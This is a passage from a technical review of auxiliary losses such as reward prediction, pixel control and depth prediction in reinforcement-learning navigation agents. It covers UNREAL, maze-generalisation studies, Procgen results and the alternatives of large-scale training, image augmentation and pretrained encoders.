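| Rewarding sequences among the 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Average uses of each rewarding moment | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of always answering "zero" | 99% | 50% |
| Lowest loss without looking at the image | 0.056 | 0.693 |

The last row uses the cross-entropy of a head that ignores the image and always outputs the true class frequencies. With uniform sampling that is $-0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 \approx 0.056$, so even perfect recognition of apples and goals could lower the loss by only that much. Balanced sampling raises the possible improvement to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, about 12 times as much, and gives the encoder 50 times as many examples of apples and goals.

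Balanced sampling also makes the head greatly overestimate the chance of reward. When it predicts a 50% chance for a view, the real chance in this example is 1%. This is harmless because nothing else uses the prediction. A value function trained on the same skewed sample would overestimate returns and bias the policy, so UNREAL balances the samples only for reward prediction.

The method still needs the agent to find some reward. In a maze with a single distant goal and no apples, an untrained agent's buffer may contain no rewarding moments to balance against the unrewarding ones. Even if the agent reaches the goal by chance, that moment drops out of the buffer after two minutes.

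### Pixel control

Pixel control provides a training signal even when the agent finds no reward. The training code takes the central 80 × 80 pixels of each image and divides them into a 20 × 20 grid of 4 × 4-pixel cells. Each cell's artificial reward $r^{(c)}$ is the average absolute change in its pixel values since the previous frame. For each cell, the network learns to predict how much change each available action would eventually lead to.

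It learns these action values by $n$-step Q-learning. For cell $c$, the loss is

$$L_Q^{(c)} = \Big( r^{(c)}_{t+1} + \gamma r^{(c)}_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r^{(c)}_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q^{(c)}(h_{t+n}, a'; \theta^-) - Q^{(c)}(h_t, a_t; \theta) \Big)^2$$

where $\theta^-$ is an earlier copy of the network's parameters. Suppose a cell changes by 0.2 and then by 0.1, the best action afterwards has an estimated value of 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With $n = 2$, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.695. If the network's estimate was 0.4, the loss pushes it up.

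The stored actions come from a policy trained to find apples and goals, not to change a particular cell. Q-learning can still use them because its target takes the value of the best next action for that cell, whatever the agent actually did next. One stream of experience can therefore train action values for all 400 cells at once.

With 17 actions in Labyrinth, the pixel-control head outputs 6,800 values at each step. It computes them from the LSTM's output, so pixel control trains both the memory and the encoder, whereas reward prediction trains only the encoder. The agent never acts on these values. Jaderberg and colleagues say in DeepMind's announcement that the task emphasises how actions affect what the agent will see, rather than prediction alone.

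### Value replay and the combined loss

Value replay trains A3C's ordinary value estimate $V(h_t)$ again on stored sequences of 20 steps, using largely the same value loss. Each time, it changes the point where it stops summing observed rewards and uses the value estimate for the remaining return. Replay lets the value function use newly learned features on past experience.

The full objective is

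$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_{c} L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

The weights for value replay and reward prediction are both 1. The weight for pixel control is drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.1 for each Labyrinth run, but it multiplies a sum over 400 cells.

### Results on 13 levels

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 Labyrinth levels: six navigation levels with fixed layouts, three with a new maze in every episode, two fruit-gathering levels and two laser-tag games. They expressed scores as a percentage of an expert human's. Jaderberg and colleagues trained each agent with 45 random settings for up to 250 million steps, and averaged the best three runs:

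| Agent | Mean score, % of human |
|---|---|
| A3C | 54 |
| A3C + value replay | 57 |
| A3C + reward prediction | 72 |
| A3C + reward prediction + value replay | 79 |
| A3C + pixel control | 81 |
| UNREAL (all three) | 87 |

The median more than doubled, from 45% to 92%. The mean rose from 54% to 87%, an increase of about 60%, although the paper describes it as more than doubling.

Value replay gives the network extra updates on old data without a new prediction problem. It added only 3 points by itself, so replay alone can't explain UNREAL's advantage. Pixel control added the most of any single loss, 27 points. But it added only 8 points to an agent that already had value replay and reward prediction, which suggests that the network learns some of the same things from the different losses.

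UNREAL's gains did not depend on choosing the best runs. It averaged 53% over all 45 settings, about the same as the three best A3C runs.

UNREAL also needed less experience, reaching A3C's best score about 10 times as fast on average and 18 times as fast on the second random-goal maze, where it matched the human score. The depth agent had reached 59% of the human score on Random Goal 2, apparently the same maze. But the two agents had different action sets and training lengths, so these figures are weak evidence of which loss is better.

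UNREAL's higher final scores are hard to interpret because it also learns ten times faster than A3C. A3C might reach the same 87% if trained ten times as long, but that would take 2.5 billion steps, and the experiments stopped at 250 million. On one fruit-gathering level, A3C learned nothing during the entire run, so the agent needed the additional losses to learn at all within that budget.

### Reconstructing the image

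An auxiliary loss can speed up early learning but make the final agent worse. In a further experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues added one of three losses to A3C: reconstructing the input image, predicting how much each region's pixels would change next, or pixel control. They tuned the settings for each separately. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than using no auxiliary loss. Predicting change did better than reconstruction, and pixel control did best.

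The agent with reconstruction would have had a higher AUC than the plain agent if measured early in training, but might have had a lower one if measured late. This is a reason to be careful with any auxiliary loss tested only in short training runs, including depth prediction.

Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction makes the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the image. An apple that covers 10 × 10 pixels takes up 1.4% of an 84 × 84 frame, so an error there barely affects the reconstruction loss. The rest of the frame is mostly walls and floors, which often shimmer and pulse in Labyrinth.

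Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) ran into a similar problem in *DARLA* when they trained an image-reconstruction network on DeepMind Lab. The strong compression they wanted made the network's reconstructions lose the objects that the agent was supposed to collect or avoid. They solved this by training the network to match another network's abstract features instead of raw pixels.

But irrelevant pixels can't be the whole explanation, because pixel control gives a blank patch of wall the same weight as an apple. The comparison with predicting change is more informative, since both losses concern the same pixel changes. Pixel control also looks further ahead and compares actions, and the result suggests that this helps.

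Depth prediction clearly helped the maze agents, even though it also has no connection to reward and its loss gives a grid cell showing bare wall the same weight as any other cell. Those two properties are therefore not enough to make a loss harmful. The difference may be that a coarse depth grid leaves out colour and texture, which are most of what a network trained with a reconstruction loss has to reproduce.

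### Mazes with new layouts

Part of this experiment used a level that generates a new maze for every episode. Pixel control again did better than predicting change, which did better than reconstruction. On the same level, Jaderberg and colleagues also tested "feature control", in which the agent learns to activate units in its own encoder instead of changing pixels. Feature control did clearly better than A3C and only slightly worse than pixel control.

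These results are better evidence of generalisation than those from the fixed mazes, because the agent cannot store the layout in its weights. Pixel control therefore improved performance on unseen layouts from the generator used in training. But the curves cover only about 80 million steps, so pixel control may only have helped the agent learn the same skill sooner.

The headline figures for UNREAL as a whole, 87% and a tenfold speed-up, are averages over three generated mazes and ten levels of other kinds, so they could be high even if the losses helped little on new mazes.

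### Reward prediction against depth prediction

Mirowski and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by adding reward prediction to their own Nav A3C agent. As in UNREAL, the head took its input from the encoder and trained on replayed frames. They also trained an agent with both reward prediction and D2, the depth head on the top LSTM. These are the AUC values in maze points:

| Maze | No auxiliary loss | Reward prediction | Depth (D2) | Both |
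|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 | 191.8 |
| Static 1 | 60.1 | 86.9 | 104.3 | 105.1 |
| Static 2 | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 | 155.5 |
| Random Goal 1 | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Random Goal 2 | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 | 80.1 |

Depth prediction had a higher AUC than reward prediction on every maze. On the four mazes where reward prediction helped, its gain was 35% to 69% of that from depth prediction. On the I-maze, reward prediction lowered the AUC by about 11%, possibly because the agent has to remember which arm holds the goal, and a head that takes three frames as input and bypasses the LSTM can't train that memory. The drop could also be noise, since the results have no error bars.

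Adding reward prediction to depth prediction made little difference. It raised the AUC by about 1 point on two mazes and lowered it on the other three. Mirowski and colleagues call the two agents comparable and give normalised averages of 0.995 for the combination and 0.981 for depth alone. These figures appear to be swapped, because dividing each AUC in their table by the best value for that maze and averaging gives 0.995 for depth alone and 0.981 for the combination.

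Reward clipping also complicates this comparison. The reward-prediction agent, like the plain one, trained on clipped rewards and the depth agents did not, so it is unknown how much of depth's lead over reward prediction is due to clipping. Two other results don't have this problem because the agents compared had the same reward treatment. Reward prediction beat the plain agent on four mazes with clipped rewards, and adding it to depth brought almost no improvement with unclipped rewards.

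The position of the head also complicates the comparison, because D2 trains the LSTMs and reward prediction does not. D1, the depth head on the encoder, is a closer match to reward prediction. Its AUC was 57.6 on Random Goal 1, against 54.4 for reward prediction, and 66.0 on Random Goal 2, against 68.3. So on the mazes with moving goals, depth had little or no advantage when both heads trained only the encoder, even though the depth agent still had unclipped rewards. On the other three mazes D1 was well ahead, for example by 153.1 to 100.6 on Static 2.

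This makes the absence of pixel control a serious gap. Pixel control trains the LSTM, as D2 does, and was the most effective single loss in the UNREAL experiments. The comparison therefore tests depth prediction in its best position against a weaker part of UNREAL. It is evidence that depth prediction beats reward prediction alone in these mazes, but not that it beats UNREAL as a whole.

Depth and reward prediction did about equally well on the two non-navigation levels. According to Mirowski and colleagues, these levels mainly require an agent to tell good objects from bad ones and to keep exploring. Reward prediction trains the first skill directly, so the result is mildly surprising on the reward-based view.

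All of these results come from one company, and the team that proposed depth prediction also ran the comparison. Every navigation maze in the comparison had a fixed layout, so it can't show which loss helps more in a new maze.

### UNREAL in unseen buildings and rooms

An early test outside mazes came from *MINOS* (2017), which introduced a simulator of indoor environments and tested agents in buildings they had not trained in. It used synthetic houses from a collection called SUNCG as well as Matterport3D scans. Besides PointGoal tasks, it set RoomGoal tasks, in which the agent had to find a type of room, such as a kitchen. An episode ended in success as soon as the agent arrived, with no stop action. These are the success rates in furnished buildings after 13.2 million training steps:

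| Task | Buildings | A3C with LSTM | UNREAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | SUNCG, 2 rooms | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| PointGoal | SUNCG, 3–5 rooms | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| PointGoal | Matterport3D, up to 10 rooms | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| PointGoal | Matterport3D, up to 24 rooms | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| RoomGoal | SUNCG, 2 rooms | 30.0% | 58.6% |
| RoomGoal | SUNCG, 3–5 rooms | 7.2% | 32.0% |
| RoomGoal | Matterport3D, up to 10 rooms | 14.0% | 14.0% |

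UNREAL was ahead in six of these seven settings and level in the other. It also led by 4 to 6 points in two sets of empty SUNCG houses. The gains were largest in the RoomGoal tasks in synthetic houses, where the agent gets a reward only when it is in the right type of room. That fits the idea that auxiliary losses help most when reward is rare.

These are real improvements in unseen buildings, but they don't show that UNREAL generalises better from what it has learned. *MINOS* gives no scores for the training buildings, so we can't compare the gaps between training and test performance. A3C's 0.0% success rate in the largest buildings suggests that it had barely learned the task. Training was also very short compared with the 250 million steps in Labyrinth, and a loss that speeds up learning helps most early on. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each Matterport3D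 figure comes from at most 180 test episodes.

Agents could also do well without auxiliary losses. On PointGoal in synthetic houses, UNREAL did worse than an agent that had no memory and chose actions by predicting future measurements, such as its distance to the goal. This happened in houses with two rooms and in empty houses with three to five.

Higgins and colleagues found a case in which UNREAL did worse than plain A3C. Their agents collected some objects and avoided others in DeepMind Lab rooms. During training, cans (good) and hats (bad) appeared only in a green room, while balloons (good) and cakes (bad) appeared in both a green and a pink room. The test put the cans and hats in the pink room, a new combination of familiar objects and a familiar room colour.

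They concluded that unsupervised data is "not a panacea for transfer performance". Their explanation is that an agent trained on reward may learn features for whole combinations, such as a can in a green room, instead of separate features for the can and the room. Reward prediction doesn't push the encoder to separate them, because the combination predicts reward well enough during training, and it may even make the encoder more likely to combine them. The test involved picking up objects in a single room, so it doesn't show how well UNREAL would navigate an unfamiliar building, but it does show that features which help an agent earn reward in training can fail after a small change in appearance.

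## The case that the maze results do not show generalisation

An agent can score well in a fixed maze by storing the layout in its weights, even if it cannot find its way around a new maze. Dhiman and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments to test whether the agent trained with depth and loop-closure losses could do more than memorise a layout.

Their standard came from classical robotics, in which a robot first explores to build a map and then uses the map to plan short routes. An agent that does this in an unfamiliar maze should find the goal slowly the first time and return to it faster. They objected that earlier work on unseen environments, including the UNREAL paper, did not measure this ability separately. An agent's score in a new maze can rise because it searches better, even if it remembers nothing about where the goal was.

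### Five stages of difficulty

The experiments used 1,100 generated mazes in DeepMind Lab. The rewards were the same as in the 2016 work, except that Dhiman's team deducted 0.2 points when the agent touched a wall. They also gave the walls random textures. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps.

| Stage | Start | Goal | Layout | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | One memorised route |
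| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | A memorised route from every starting point |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Memory of where the goal is in this episode |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | The same, plus knowing its own position |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | Memory of both the goal and the maze |

In the first four stages, the team trained and tested each agent in a single maze, and repeated this for ten mazes. Stage 4 corresponds to the random-goal mazes of 2016. In stage 5, each training episode used a maze drawn from a set of up to 1,000. The team tested these agents on ten of the training mazes and, separately, on 100 unseen mazes.

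### Measuring whether the agent uses a map

One measure compares the time the agent takes to find the goal first with the average time it takes to return. If the agent reaches the goal $N$ times in an episode, at steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the latency ratio is

$$\frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N - \tau_1)/(N-1)}$$

One measure divides the number of steps an agent takes to first reach the goal by the average number it takes to reach it again. If the agent reaches the goal at steps 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, it takes 400 steps the first time and an average of 200 after that, so the ratio is 2. An agent that searches from scratch every time scores about 1. The best 2016 agent with the D2 depth loss scored 2.0 on the small random-goal maze and 1.03 on the large one.

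A ratio of 1 is a bad sign only if the goal moves between episodes. An agent that has memorised a fixed goal goes straight there the first time, so it can't get any faster on later visits. The ratio also requires at least two visits, so it leaves out episodes in which the agent never returned to the goal.

The other measure, distance inefficiency, covers the trips after the first visit. With $d_i$ as the distance the agent travels on its trip to the $i$-th visit and $\ell_i$ as the approximate shortest distance for that trip, it is

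$$\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{N} d_i}{\sum_{i=2}^{N} \ell_i}$$

If three return trips have shortest distances of 6, 10 and 4 squares, and the agent travels 9, 14 and 7, its inefficiency is 30 / 20 = 1.5. A perfect agent scores 1. Unlike SPL, this measure adds up the distances before dividing, so long trips count for more.

### Results on familiar and unseen mazes

When the goal and layout were both fixed, distance inefficiency was close to 1, so the agents had learned nearly optimal routes. When only the goal moved, the latency ratio was above 1 on average. The agents were remembering the goal within an episode and using what they knew of the maze to return to it, but their routes were clearly longer than necessary.

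In the 100 unseen mazes, the latency ratio did not show that agents returned to the goal faster than they had first found it. Average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but stayed level at 500 and 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 mazes were varied enough to teach it. Removing the apples or the random textures from the test mazes made no significant difference.

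Agents trained on 1,000 mazes were also tested in two very simple ones. On a square loop with two routes to the goal, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8), no better than chance, because it tended to set off in whatever direction it was facing. In the other maze, where the choice did not depend on the starting direction, the figure was 42.6%, but the error of ±35.1 points makes that weak evidence either way.

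The paper's stage 5 results suggest a failure of learning more than a generalisation gap, although the paper concludes that the agent "fails to transfer" its ability to use a map to unseen mazes. The agents trained on 1,000 mazes had a latency ratio close to 1 even on the ten test mazes that came from their training set. With so many layouts to deal with, they apparently never learned to use a map. Longer training or a better memory might have fixed this.

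Either way, the objection to the 2016 results still applies. That an agent can return quickly to a goal in one well-practised maze is no evidence that the same training method would produce an agent that can do this in a new maze.

### What was missing from the comparison

The agent in these experiments had both depth heads and the loop-closure head, so those losses were not enough to make it use a map in unseen mazes. It's harder to say whether the losses helped, because Dhiman and colleagues did not train a matching agent without them. Such an agent might have earned less reward in the unseen mazes, or needed more training to earn the same amount. The researchers included the losses to speed up training and did not set out to test them.

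The network was also a simplified version of the 2016 agent. It lacked the velocity input, so it had to infer its own movement from images and actions, which matters particularly for loop closure.

Mirowski and colleagues had expected procedurally generated mazes to strain their agents' memory. They recommended giving future agents an external memory, a separate store that the network can write to and read from.

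Two other experiments suggest that memory is a large part of the problem. *RL$^2$* (2016) gave a recurrent agent two attempts at each small random maze and checked whether the second route was at least as short as the first. The agent reused what it had learned, but not perfectly, and it improved less often in larger mazes. Its findings predate the 2018 study and are less pessimistic, though the small mazes measured only 5 × 5.

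In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent received a map of each maze. It trained on only 100 mazes, none larger than 13 × 13, yet found more than 90% of the targets in larger test mazes. A hundred training mazes can therefore be enough to learn navigation that carries over to new layouts, at least when the agent does not have to discover and remember the layout itself.

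### Adding a memory and a contrastive loss

Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, tested the combination recommended in the 2016 paper. Their agent had an LSTM and an external memory that stored image features and recurrent states from earlier in the episode. A contrastive loss trained the recurrent state to distinguish the features of true future images from those of false ones. They compared versions with and without each part, and also tried reconstructing the image and reward instead of using the contrastive loss.

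Four of the 13 tasks involved returning to a goal whose position changed every episode, one of them in a procedurally generated maze. Agents trained on a small and a large version of each task. The held-out levels had new sizes and visual details. One set was sized between the two training versions, and another was larger than both.

The agent with an LSTM, external memory and contrastive loss did best overall, and the ranking was almost always the same on the held-out levels. The paper concludes that adding a self-supervised loss to an agent with external memory improves its performance on held-out levels. It provides the matched comparison that the 2018 study lacked, but covers many tasks besides navigation, such as spotting the difference between two rooms. In the generated maze, where the goal was visible, the agent with external memory but no auxiliary loss already scored above human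 level. None of the agents generalised fully on the harder tasks, and they did worst on levels larger than those in training.

### Scores and gaps in generated games

The most informative controlled test of self-supervised losses uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from a generator. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, started from MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. They added one of three losses:

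- The contrastive loss made the agent pick out the features of the true future image from false ones, given the actions in between.
- The self-predictive loss made it predict those future features directly, without false examples.
- The reconstruction loss made it reproduce the image itself.

Each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames. These are average scores over the 16 games, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score:

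| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| With reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| With self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

All three losses raised scores on both training and unseen levels and narrowed the gap between them. The contrastive loss added 0.06 on training levels and 0.13 on unseen ones. Each agent had only three to five runs, but the worst contrastive run on unseen levels (0.61) still beat the best plain one (0.55).

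Faster learning explains part of the improvement, since the contrastive agent needed only 10 million frames to match the plain agent's final score on unseen levels. But Anand and colleagues also compared agents at equal training scores, and those with a self-supervised loss generally did better on unseen levels. A loss that only sped up learning would not produce that difference, so this is good evidence that an auxiliary loss can improve generalisation itself.

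The benefit depended on how many levels the agent trained on:

| Training levels | MuZero, training / unseen | With contrastive loss, training / unseen | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.66 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.22 to 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.02 |

With ten levels, the loss barely helped, presumably because the agent could predict the future in those levels without learning much that applied elsewhere. With unlimited levels, there was almost no gap between training and unseen scores, yet the loss still added 0.12 to the score on unseen levels. Most of the rows other than the 500-level one come from a single run per agent, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

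MuZero plans with the model that these losses train. Navigation agents like those in the maze experiments have no such model, so they could gain less from the losses. Anand and colleagues also tested an agent that learned a model but did not plan with it. Adding reconstruction raised its score from 0.60 to 0.66 on training levels and from 0.45 to 0.54 on unseen ones, so better planning does not explain the whole benefit.

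Surprisingly, reconstruction helped, although it lowered final scores in the UNREAL experiments. However, the loss here was different because it included both the average error over all pixels and the largest error on any single pixel. The second term stops the network from leaving out small objects that are hard to draw.

The benefit did not extend to new tasks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, MuZero trained on 45 tasks and then attempted others without further training. It succeeded 17.7% of the time without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. After training on ten tasks, it did slightly worse with reconstruction (25.0%, against 26.5% without it) and much worse with the contrastive loss (17.0%).

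### Results with PPO

PPO is closer to the agents used in navigation, and the evidence from it is weaker. In *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*, Mazoure, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no unsupervised auxiliary loss that had substantially improved performance on unseen tasks over training on reward alone. They trained PPO agents on 200 Procgen levels per game for 8 million steps, with ten runs each. CURL, an existing contrastive loss that matches altered copies of the same image, scored higher than plain PPO on eight games, lower on six and the same on two, and the difference was never more than 0.6 points.

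Their own method, CTRL, did better than plain PPO on 13 of the 16 games. It groups stretches of play in which the agent behaves similarly and trains the encoder to give them similar features. But CTRL isn't an auxiliary loss in the usual sense, because it replaces the reward signal in the encoder instead of adding to it, so only the policy layer learns from reward. Its designers suspected that reward makes the encoder overfit. The main results give scores only on unseen levels, after fairly short training, so they can't show whether CTRL narrowed the generalisation gap or just learned sooner. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two more self-supervised methods, CSSC and DRIBO, that improved results on Procgen games.

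Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same loss can help one algorithm and not another. Predicting how actions change the game improved results for PPG and DCPG but not for PPO. PPG and DCPG are relatives of PPO that periodically train on much larger batches of experience. Another loss, MICo, which arranges features according to differences in expected return, generally made agents worse.

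They also put the worry about memorisation into mathematical form. Let $I(Z;L)$ be the information that the policy's features $Z$ carry about which training level $L$ the agent is in. For $|L|$ training levels,

$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

where $D/2$ is the largest size a return can have. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, $I(Z;L)$ is $\log 200 \approx 5.3$ and the gap can be at most $0.23D$. With ten levels the limit is $0.68D$, and with 1,000 it is $0.12D$. More levels therefore limit the damage even if the agent can recognise every one of them. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an agent whose features identify the level may still generalise well.

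An auxiliary loss could raise or lower the amount of level information that an agent's features retain. In Garcin and colleagues' measurements, dynamics prediction raised the share of available level information retained by PPO's features from 52% to 61%, but lowered it from 76% to 71% for PPG and from 76% to 70% for DCPG. The loss helped PPG and DCPG, where the share fell, but not PPO, where it rose. A depth loss could also raise the share in a single fixed maze, where recognising the corridor is enough to know the depth of everything in view.

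### The maze games

The Procgen averages hide the results that matter most for navigation. In the game Maze, the agent has to find its way through a new maze seen from above. None of the losses clearly helped Anand and colleagues' MuZero agents there:

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| With reconstruction | 0.54 | −0.19 | 0.73 |
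| With contrastive loss | 0.38 | −0.39 | 0.77 |
| With self-predictive loss | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0.75 |

The contrastive loss narrowed the gap only because the training score fell even more than the score on unseen levels. All four agents also scored below zero in unseen mazes. Keshari (2026) explains in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that zero on this scale is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen.

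Keshari argues that every generalisation gap should be reported with the score of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. For example, in Heist, another maze-like game, PPO agents trained on 200 levels scored 2.88 on unseen levels after 8 million steps, while random actions scored 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 from random actions, but did not improve their score on unseen levels. These agents had no auxiliary loss, and their results are what the memorisation objection predicts.

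Scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. The same Heist agents scored only 0.45 on unseen levels when they always took their most probable action instead of sampling from their policy. One plausible reason is that an agent with no randomness can repeat the same mistake until the episode ends. A similar problem may have contributed to MuZero's negative scores.

Mazoure and colleagues' results on the maze games were not much more encouraging. On Maze, plain PPO scored 5.4, CURL 5.4 and CTRL 5.7. On Heist, they scored 2.7, 2.5 and 3.1, all slightly below Keshari's figure for random actions, although the two test set-ups may differ. If no agent has learned to play unseen levels better than chance, we can't learn much about the losses by comparing their scores.

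Procgen also can't isolate the effect of a new layout, because a new level changes the layout, colours and objects together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises purely procedural benchmarks for this lack of control and recommends environments in which researchers can vary one factor at a time. The large average gains from self-supervised losses might therefore come mostly from helping agents handle unfamiliar colours and objects, which would explain why the losses helped agents so little in new mazes.

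## The case that scale, image augmentation and pretraining do more

The agents described so far trained for at most 250 million steps, and nearly all learned visual features from scratch while learning to navigate. Auxiliary losses may have helped them only because of those limits. With enough experience, reward alone might train good features, and an agent that starts with a good encoder might gain little from also predicting depth or pixel changes. On this view, researchers would do better to train for longer, vary the training images, or start from a pretrained encoder.

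### PointGoal navigation with 2.5 billion steps

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained PointGoal agents for 2.5 billion steps, about 33 times as long as the *Habitat* agents. The method spreads ordinary PPO over many GPUs. Each of 64 workers runs four agents in different buildings, collects up to 128 steps from each agent and computes a gradient. The workers then average their gradients and make the same update. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so the slowest workers stop collecting early once a set share of the others (60% worked well) have finished.

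The run took 2.75 days on 64 V100 GPUs, or about 180 GPU-days. At one step per second, a person would need 80 years to gather the same experience.

In unseen Gibson buildings, the agent with a depth sensor succeeded in 99.9% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.959. The colour agent is a better comparison for work on depth prediction because it had no depth sensor. It succeeded in 99.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.929. Neither agent was trained with an auxiliary loss.

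The improvement came from more training buildings as well as more steps. A depth agent trained in 72 buildings failed in 3.3% of episodes in unseen buildings, and adding the 90 Matterport3D buildings cut this to 0.4%. Adding badly reconstructed Gibson scans helped about as much. By comparison, a better encoder design raised SPL by only 0.003.

Training on reward alone also gave the colour encoder features that were useful for other tasks. Wijmans and colleagues froze the encoder and used it to train new policies for exploring a building and for getting as far as possible from the starting point. These policies did much better than ones using an encoder trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Auxiliary losses are meant to produce such general features, but here a long enough training run produced them without an auxiliary loss.

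The agents also had other help in training. At every step, their reward included the change in walking distance to the goal, which is a privileged signal even though it comes through the reward rather than an auxiliary loss. They also had a perfect position sensor. Without it, an agent using colour images had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion, so scale did not solve that harder version of the task.

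The agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached 90% of their peak performance within 100 million steps, which takes about a day on eight GPUs. Most of the training went into the remaining 10%. If the fivefold reduction in training that Desai and Lee found applied to the full run, it would save about 144 GPU-days, but Wijmans and colleagues had no agent with an auxiliary loss to test this.

### From PointGoal to ObjectGoal

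The same training method did poorly when the agent had to find an object. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) report that a DD-PPO baseline succeeded in only 6.2% of test episodes in the 2020 Habitat challenge. They point out that a PointGoal agent can measure its progress with its position sensor, whereas an ObjectGoal agent has to search. Their own agent reached 24.5%, but it had an exploration reward and labels for the objects in view as well as auxiliary losses, so the improvement can't be attributed to the losses alone.

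Later work suggests that larger networks and more varied training can also solve much of this problem. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an ObjectGoal agent by reinforcement learning in up to 150,000 computer-generated houses. They again used DD-PPO, but replaced the small recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer's memory covers every earlier step of the episode. The agent's vision encoder, DINOv2, was pretrained on a large image collection, and its weights stay frozen.

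The agent sees only colour images and has a policy head and a value head but no auxiliary heads. Training covered hundreds of millions of steps and took about 4.5 days on 32 GPUs. On CHORES-S, a benchmark in generated houses, the agent succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for the previous best agent, which had learned by imitating shortest paths.

Zeng and colleagues showed that good ObjectGoal navigation is possible without auxiliary losses. But we can't tell how much of their agent's success came from scale alone, because it also had a pretrained encoder and a better memory. Nor can its 85.5% success rate in generated houses be compared directly with the 24.5% in scanned buildings.

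### Image augmentation against self-supervised losses

Image augmentation changes the training images but not the loss, so it needs no extra head or targets. In a random crop, for example, the simulator renders a 100 × 100 pixel image and the agent trains on a randomly placed 84 × 84 window. The network has to choose good actions wherever the window falls, so it learns features that are robust to small shifts.

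Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested whether self-supervised losses add anything to this. Their main experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged cheetah run. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per task.

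They compared agents by how far each one was above or below the average of all the agents tested. If $x_{A,e}$ is agent $A$'s typical score on task $e$, and $m_e$ and $s_e$ are the mean and standard deviation over all agents on that task, the relative score is

$$S_A = \sum_{e} \frac{x_{A,e} - m_e}{s_e}$$

An agent that is one standard deviation above average on all six tasks gets a 6. These are some of the results:

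| Agent | Self-supervised loss | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | None | −8.9 |
| SAC, random crop | None | 1.0 |
| SAC, random crop | CURL (contrastive) | 1.1 |
| SAC, random crop | Reward prediction | 3.8 |
| SAC, random crop | DINO (matches two altered copies of an image) | 4.0 |
| SAC, tuned crop | Best combination from the search | 5.5 |
| RAD | None | 5.3 |
| DrQ | None | 6.0 |

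RAD and DrQ are existing methods that rely only on augmentation. RAD mostly shifts the image within a larger frame, while DrQ averages its value estimates over two shifted copies. No single auxiliary loss matched either method. Of the 19 losses and hand-made combinations tested, 11 did no better than the same random crop without an auxiliary loss, and two did worse than SAC without augmentation.

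The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a better combination automatically. Each candidate setting specifies a weight for every loss and a crop size, and the algorithm repeatedly moves the candidates towards the best settings found so far. The first version tested 50 candidates over 15 generations with five runs each, which took about 3,750 training runs on the cheetah task alone. A later search over all six tasks found the best combination, which relied mostly on predicting both the action and the reward from two consecutive images. It still scored below DrQ.

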